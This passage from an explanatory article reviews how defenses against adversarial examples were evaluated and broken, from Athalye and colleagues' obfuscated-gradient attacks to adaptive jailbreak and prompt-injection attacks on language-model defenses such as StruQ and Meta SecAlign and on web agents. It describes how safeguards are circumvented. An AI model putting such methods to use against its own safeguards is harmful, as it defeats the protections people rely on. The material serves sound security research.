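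Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of a digit. Given an input, the defense searches for the z whose image is closest to it, then classifies that image instead of the input. An attacker can also search over z for a generated image that is close to the original but gets the wrong label. A perfect version of the defense would leave that image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it.

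The real version's search often misses the closest match and shifts the image enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded in only 45% of attempts. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, the other defense with a long loop, so reparameterization worked in their study only against an idealized defense.

### Five warning signs

An evaluator may not know that a defense obfuscates its gradients, and its designers may not know either. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make anyone suspicious:

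1. A single-step attack beats an iterative one. Many small steps should find everything that one large step finds, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack, which does not use the model's internals, beats a white-box attack. Someone with full access can do everything an outsider can, so the extra information must be misleading the search.
3. An attack with no limit on distortion fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so success should reach 100%.
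4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit is a very inefficient search, and a working gradient should do better.
5. A larger distortion limit does not raise the success rate. Every image allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, and so are many more.

All five signs compare an attack with one that should be weaker, or with a result that must be possible, so they can reveal a bad attack before anyone has found a good one. In a talk on evaluation, Athalye and colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against distortion, since a curve that rises or levels off above zero shows that the attack has stalled. They warned that a defense that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients.

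### Nine defenses from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues studied nine of the 13 defense papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They chose the ones that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. The four they left out included two with proofs and one that claimed security only against black-box attackers.

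Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits on distortion and attacker knowledge that each defense's designers had set. Athalye and colleagues won a best paper award for the work at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

The table gives each defense's robust accuracy under the new attacks. An L-infinity limit of 0.031 lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 256. Several designers had also combined their method with adversarial training, but the figures for the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients exclude that training.

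| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Distortion limit | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (scaled L2) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
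| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (scaled L2) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L-infinity) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L-infinity) | 15% |

The datasets and limits differ between rows, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. Defense-GAN's 55% is for MNIST, a much easier task than CIFAR-10. But the scaled limit of 0.005 corresponds to an ordinary L2 distance of about 4 on MNIST, enough for people to start noticing the change, and the attack still failed more often than it succeeded.

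Thermometer encoding, which had produced one of the most impressive results, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because 0.66 is greater than 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6. The designers wanted to break the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, 2018) reported that combining the encoding with adversarial training raised the best accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

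The second warning sign appeared in the designers' own results, where adversarial examples from another model cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at about 80%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the original attack, then applied BPDA. They replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the same threshold, which gave the backward pass a usable gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. They explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and so had not learned to resist a stronger one.

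### What the defenders had claimed

Breaking a defense doesn't always show that the claims made for it were false. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to remove perturbations before classification. One of their methods, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from a database of a million small patches taken from unaltered images. They reported that their best defense stopped 60% of strong "gray-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights but doesn't know about the defense.

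The attack that reduced accuracy to zero used knowledge of the defense, so it is consistent with the 60% figure. But it undermines another argument by Guo and colleagues, that a random step without a usable gradient would be difficult to attack even for someone who knew about it. After corresponding with them, Athalye and colleagues added that the defense may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. That would be a narrower claim, and it depends on keeping that detail secret.

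Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that adversarial examples differ from ordinary images in how their distances to neighboring images are distributed inside the network. They trained a detector on this difference and attacked it themselves. When the detector used every layer, the attack failed 100% of the time. Because the attack had no fixed limit on distortion, its failure is the third warning sign. Athalye and colleagues got past the detector with high-confidence adversarial examples, without taking the detector into account.

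Ma and colleagues replied that they were characterizing adversarial examples "instead of proposing a perfect detection method". They also retrained their networks with batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales the values between layers, and then caught about 96% of high-confidence attacks. This result addresses the attack that had evaded their detector, but it does not show how well the improved version would detect attacks designed to evade it.

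In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues said they had reproduced the original claims against the original attacks and shown their results to the defenses' designers. They conceded that they had broken the parts of some defenses separately, and that they usually hadn't tested a defense in combination with adversarial training. They argued that several weak defenses rarely make a strong one unless there is a reason to think each covers another's weakness. That argument is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than an attack on the full combination. They did test two defenses combined with adversarial training. The thermometer network did worse than adversarial training alone, and adding PixelDefend to adversarial training brought no improvement.

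### The defense that held

The strongest defense in the study was adversarial training in the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The defender chooses network weights θ to minimize the average, over all training images, of

max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ)

where y is the correct label of image x and no pixel value may change by more than ε. The inner maximum is the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the limit. Nobody can compute it exactly, so the training program estimates it with projected gradient descent. It takes several steps that raise the loss, moving any pixel that has strayed too far back within the limit after each one. It then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the resulting image correctly, and repeats this throughout training.

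Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network to 47% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, which was consistent with its designers' claims. They believed the method does not obfuscate gradients and noted that its designers had already checked for all five warning signs. The network trains against a strong iterative attack, so it can't do well just by making the gradient useless to a weak attack.

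The claims for cascade adversarial training also held up, but they were much more modest. The method saves time by making some adversarial examples on an earlier network and the rest with single-step attacks. Its designers had tested it with Carlini and Wagner's attack and reported about 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, while Madry's version achieved over 70% at the same limit.

At 47% accuracy, an attacker can still fool the network on more than half of the test images with changes people can barely see, and a better attack could lower the accuracy further. Training only on L-infinity perturbations gives limited robustness to perturbations measured with other distances. Researchers had also found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet.

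## What a sound evaluation requires, from image classifiers to language models

Nearly all the designers of the defenses that failed in 2018 had tested them, some with several attacks. Athalye and colleagues ended their paper with advice on testing defenses properly, most of it about what to do before running the attack.

### From threat model to final attack

The evaluator starts by writing down the threat model. Researchers used labels such as "white-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently, so Athalye and colleagues suggested listing what the attacker knows: the network's design and weights, the training procedure and data, and any random choices the defense makes. If the weights are secret, the list should also include whether the attacker can query the network and what those queries return. Defenders may keep some things secret, but a convincing threat model at least lets the attacker know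 the design and training procedure and send queries. It also puts no artificial limit on the attacker's computation, because a network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes a second.

The designers of a defense next need to make a claim that somebody else could prove wrong. The paper's example is 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker under an L-infinity limit of 0.031. To make such a claim testable, the designers have to publish every setting, and preferably the code and a trained model. Only four of the nine defenses had complete public code. Athalye and his co-authors later said they had spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as evaluating them.

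The evaluation ends with an adaptive attack on the finished defense. If the designers then change the defense, they need a new attack that takes the change into account. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, used a toy cipher to explain why old attacks are not enough. The cipher shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and an attacker reads the message by shifting the letters back 13 places. Changing the shift to 14 places defeats that attack, but the new cipher is just as weak.

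Evaluators who run several attacks also have to combine the results correctly. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools images 51 to 100. Each attack leaves accuracy at 50%, so reporting the best single attack gives 50%. But a real attacker can run both on every image and keep whichever result works, so the true robust accuracy is 0%. If f is 1 when the network is still right and 0 when the attack fools it, the evaluator should report

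mean over images of ( min over attacks of f )

and not the minimum over attacks of the mean over images. In practice the two figures are often close, but only the per-image figure describes an attacker who can choose.

### The 2019 checklist

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded this advice into a long checklist. The nine authors included Nicolas Papernot, who had helped invent defensive distillation, and Aleksander Madry. They pointed out that random testing is a poor substitute for an attack. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

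Besides the 2018 advice and checks for the five warning signs, the main items are:

- Attack the whole defense, with a loss function that suits it, and not only with the attack used in training.
- Report accuracy on unaltered inputs. If the defense rejects suspicious inputs, show how many ordinary ones it rejects too.
- Double the number of attack steps and check that the success rate stays the same.
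- Try transfer attacks and attacks that need no gradient, and compare them with the white-box attack image by image.
- If the defense is random, fix the random choices and confirm that the attack then works.
- Try any newly invented attack on models that are known to be weak, to make sure that it can succeed at all.

Some results are impossible for any defense. With an L-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray square, so a classifier with ten equally common classes can classify at most 10% of them correctly.

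The checklist also corrected a misreading of Carlini and Wagner's paper on detectors. They had included an attacker unaware of the detector only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. They regretted not saying so, and asked researchers not to cite the paper as a reason to test against such an attacker.

Carlini and colleagues told readers not to follow the list mindlessly. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses, including Madry's, did not satisfy them all.

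Some later papers contained errors that a reviewer could have caught with simple arithmetic. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) described a defense from a leading security conference whose designers reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a distortion limit of 0.5. They also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). Carlini changed one line of their evaluation code and accuracy fell to 0%. The designers revised the defense twice, and each time he broke it by changing one more line. The previous year, the same conference had accepted a paper with results for a distortion of 2.5, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Carlini picked these papers because of their errors, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors are.

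### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests

Most researchers adopted the central recommendation, to test defenses with adaptive attacks. The share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from three leading machine learning conferences.

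The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the k largest neuron outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the network's scores jump, so a gradient attack has no smooth slope to follow. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image. Their attack cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defense from 50.0% to 0.16%, so adding the defense had made the network weaker.

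Another defense combined several models with four loss terms and a detector. Its designers attacked all the parts together and could not break it, even with large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms had much influence on the class scores. They attacked that term, imitated the scores of ordinary images to get past the detector, and reduced accuracy to 1%.

In every case, the attack by Tramèr and colleagues was simpler than the one the designers had tried, and it used only known techniques. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The designers of twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues had picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for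 the whole field. They acknowledged that some of the underlying techniques might help if tested properly.

### What a standard attack can automate

Also in 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three of the attacks use gradients and the fourth uses random search. AutoAttack follows the per-image rule, counting an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses the package to rank defenses under identical conditions. In 2024 the best networks on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of about 75% at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the limit at which Madry's network had scored 47% in 2018. The 2024 networks were mostly larger and adversarially trained on more images.

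AutoAttack makes results comparable and catches many weak evaluations, but it can't adapt to an unfamiliar design. RobustBench generally excludes defenses with the features that produced obfuscated gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. A high AutoAttack score is therefore good evidence that an ordinary adversarially trained network is robust, but much weaker evidence for a new kind of defense.

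### Objections to the research

All of these tests assume that the attacker can make only small changes to an input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected that most papers on defenses studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem. A spammer, for instance, can write a new email instead of slightly altering an existing one.

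Carlini and colleagues agreed that the small-change threat model is "highly limited". They also conceded that one popular example, fooling a self-driving car with an altered road sign, may matter little in practice because few people would profit from it. They defended the threat model because it is precise enough to test, and because a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer limits. The second reason is a good one for taking successful attacks seriously, but it gives much less support to successful defenses, since a network that resists small changes may still be easy to fool with large ones.

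In a 2022 essay, *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that he and Wagner should have made clear that other kinds of change matter. He added that five years later, researchers still had no good replacement for the usual distances.

Others doubted that breaking defenses teaches much. A security conference rejected Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper when they first submitted it. According to Carlini, the reviewers found "no real insights" and limited novelty. By 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. Carlini calls citations a terrible measure of impact, and says that far less cited papers on breaking ciphers mattered about a hundred times more. He also thinks the paper's attack was needlessly complicated, because plain gradient descent works nearly as well.

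The early attacks taught researchers general lessons about why gradients mislead, how to get around the problem, and which defense survived. Later attacks have often repeated those lessons. After breaking the 2024 defense for the third time, Carlini wrote that there was nothing new to learn from it. Somebody still has to re-evaluate defenses, though. In 2019 he and his co-authors counted about one paper doing so for every ten that proposed defenses.

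### Twelve defenses for language models

Language models face two related threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections, choosing for each defense the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model proposed changes. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants.

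| Type of defense | Defenses | Success of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on sample attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters that flag hostile text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
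| Checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case, and 95% |

Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The figures in the table come from different benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues warned against using them to rank the defenses. The attack on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defense worked and 76% of the time otherwise.

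On a subset of the tests, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the humans, since hundreds of them competed with one program. Still, with image classifiers the reverse is true, and simple programs break them far better than people can. Text is harder to attack with gradients because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.

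Nasr and colleagues wrote that adaptive evaluation was now "strictly worse" than it had been a decade earlier. Designers of language-model defenses mostly reused fixed lists of old attack prompts, or ran a generic attack with little computing power and without adapting it to the defense. This description is fair, but the comparison with a decade earlier is doubtful, because Tramèr and Carlini, who both worked on the 2025 study, had found that almost no defenses faced adaptive attacks in 2017. The field had slipped back from the standards of 2020, which were much higher than those of 2015.

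### Two defenses from Wagner's group

Wagner's group at Berkeley developed StruQ and worked with Meta to develop Meta SecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design StruQ, also helped run the study that broke it.

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) took the idea for *StruQ* from database security. If a program sends a database its commands and a customer's data in a single string, an attacker can disguise a command as data. Programmers solved this by sending the two separately. StruQ likewise puts the developer's instructions and the outside data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved markers, and a filter removes any copies of those markers from the data. The researchers then train the model on both ordinary examples and ones with instructions planted in the data, so that it learns to ignore those instructions.

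StruQ cut the success rate of hand-written attacks to below 2%. Against Llama, an open model from Meta, it cut the success rate of an attack written by another language model from 97% to 9%, and that of a gradient-based attack called GCG from 97% to 58%. The designers also tried to get past their own filter with imitations of the markers, which succeeded at most 1% of the time. They said that StruQ was not yet fully secure, and the 100% success rate in the 2025 study shows that the weakness they reported was much worse than they had measured.

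Their next defense, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer an answer to the real instruction over an answer to the planted one. *SecAlign* (2024) describes the method as effective even against optimized attacks, but not as a standalone solution. In training, the planted instruction always came at the end of the data, so larger models learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's own request. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that a Llama model with SecAlign completed 6.2% of tasks on AgentDojo, a test of models that use tools such as email and files, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model.

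Meta SecAlign fixes this by putting some instructions at the beginning of the data and using the model's own answers as training examples. Task completion rose to 84.5%, and the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell to 1.9%, from 14.7% against the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues ran their own search attack on the same benchmark and succeeded 96% of the time. The fixed attacks were a weak test because they rarely succeeded even without the defense.

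Nasr and colleagues concluded that Meta SecAlign provides "essentially no protection against adaptive adversaries". That is true of an attacker who can run their search, but the defense makes some adaptive attacks harder. In its designers' tests, GCG succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended model and 47.1% against the defended one. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Chen and colleagues cited the 2025 study and agreed that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". They pointed to newer work by the group, including SecPO, which uses adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues had also pointed to adversarial training, because it was the method that had worked on images.

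### Adaptive tests in 2026

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how much a fixed test can mislead. They compared a standard list of jailbreak prompts with an attacking model that had up to ten tries at each of 300 harmful requests. On Qwen, a small open model, with no defense, 34.0% of attacks succeeded using the fixed list and 74.3% using the attacking model. With the best defense, which adds safety instructions and has the model review its own answer, the rates were 9.7% and 45.0%. On the other model they tested, the fixed list made the weaker of two defenses look stronger.

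Most of the increase on Qwen came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the model's replies still beat the best defense on 41. As with the per-image rule, a request counts as lost if any attempt succeeds. The attacker was a small model, so a stronger one might well do better. The defense also raised the models' refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points.

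Web agents, which click and type on a user's behalf, do no better. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on 360 pages built to imitate ten real websites. The attacker knew how each defense worked, but not its weights, and had up to ten rounds of feedback to revise a page. An attack counted only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defense raised an alarm. On average, attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time across ten defense setups for agents that work from screenshots, and 91.99% across eleven for agents that can also read the page's code. A real attacker might not get such detailed feedback from the defense, though some of the pages also fooled other agents without further changes.

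### AI systems as testers

Adaptive testing takes so much expert work that researchers have begun to ask whether AI systems could do it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked language models to break published defenses against adversarial examples, as Carlini had spent years doing. Their agent broke 75% of the defenses written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of those with real research code. With a stronger model, it broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defenses (21%), so success on practice problems is a poor guide to usefulness in research.

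Those results date from March 2025, and AI systems have since moved from breaking individual defenses to designing attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reported that an automated research process had discovered better attack algorithms for language models than the existing ones. This casts doubt on the 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated. That was true of a fixed package like AutoAttack, but an AI system can read a defense's paper and code, guess its weak point and write a new attack, as Tramèr and colleagues did.
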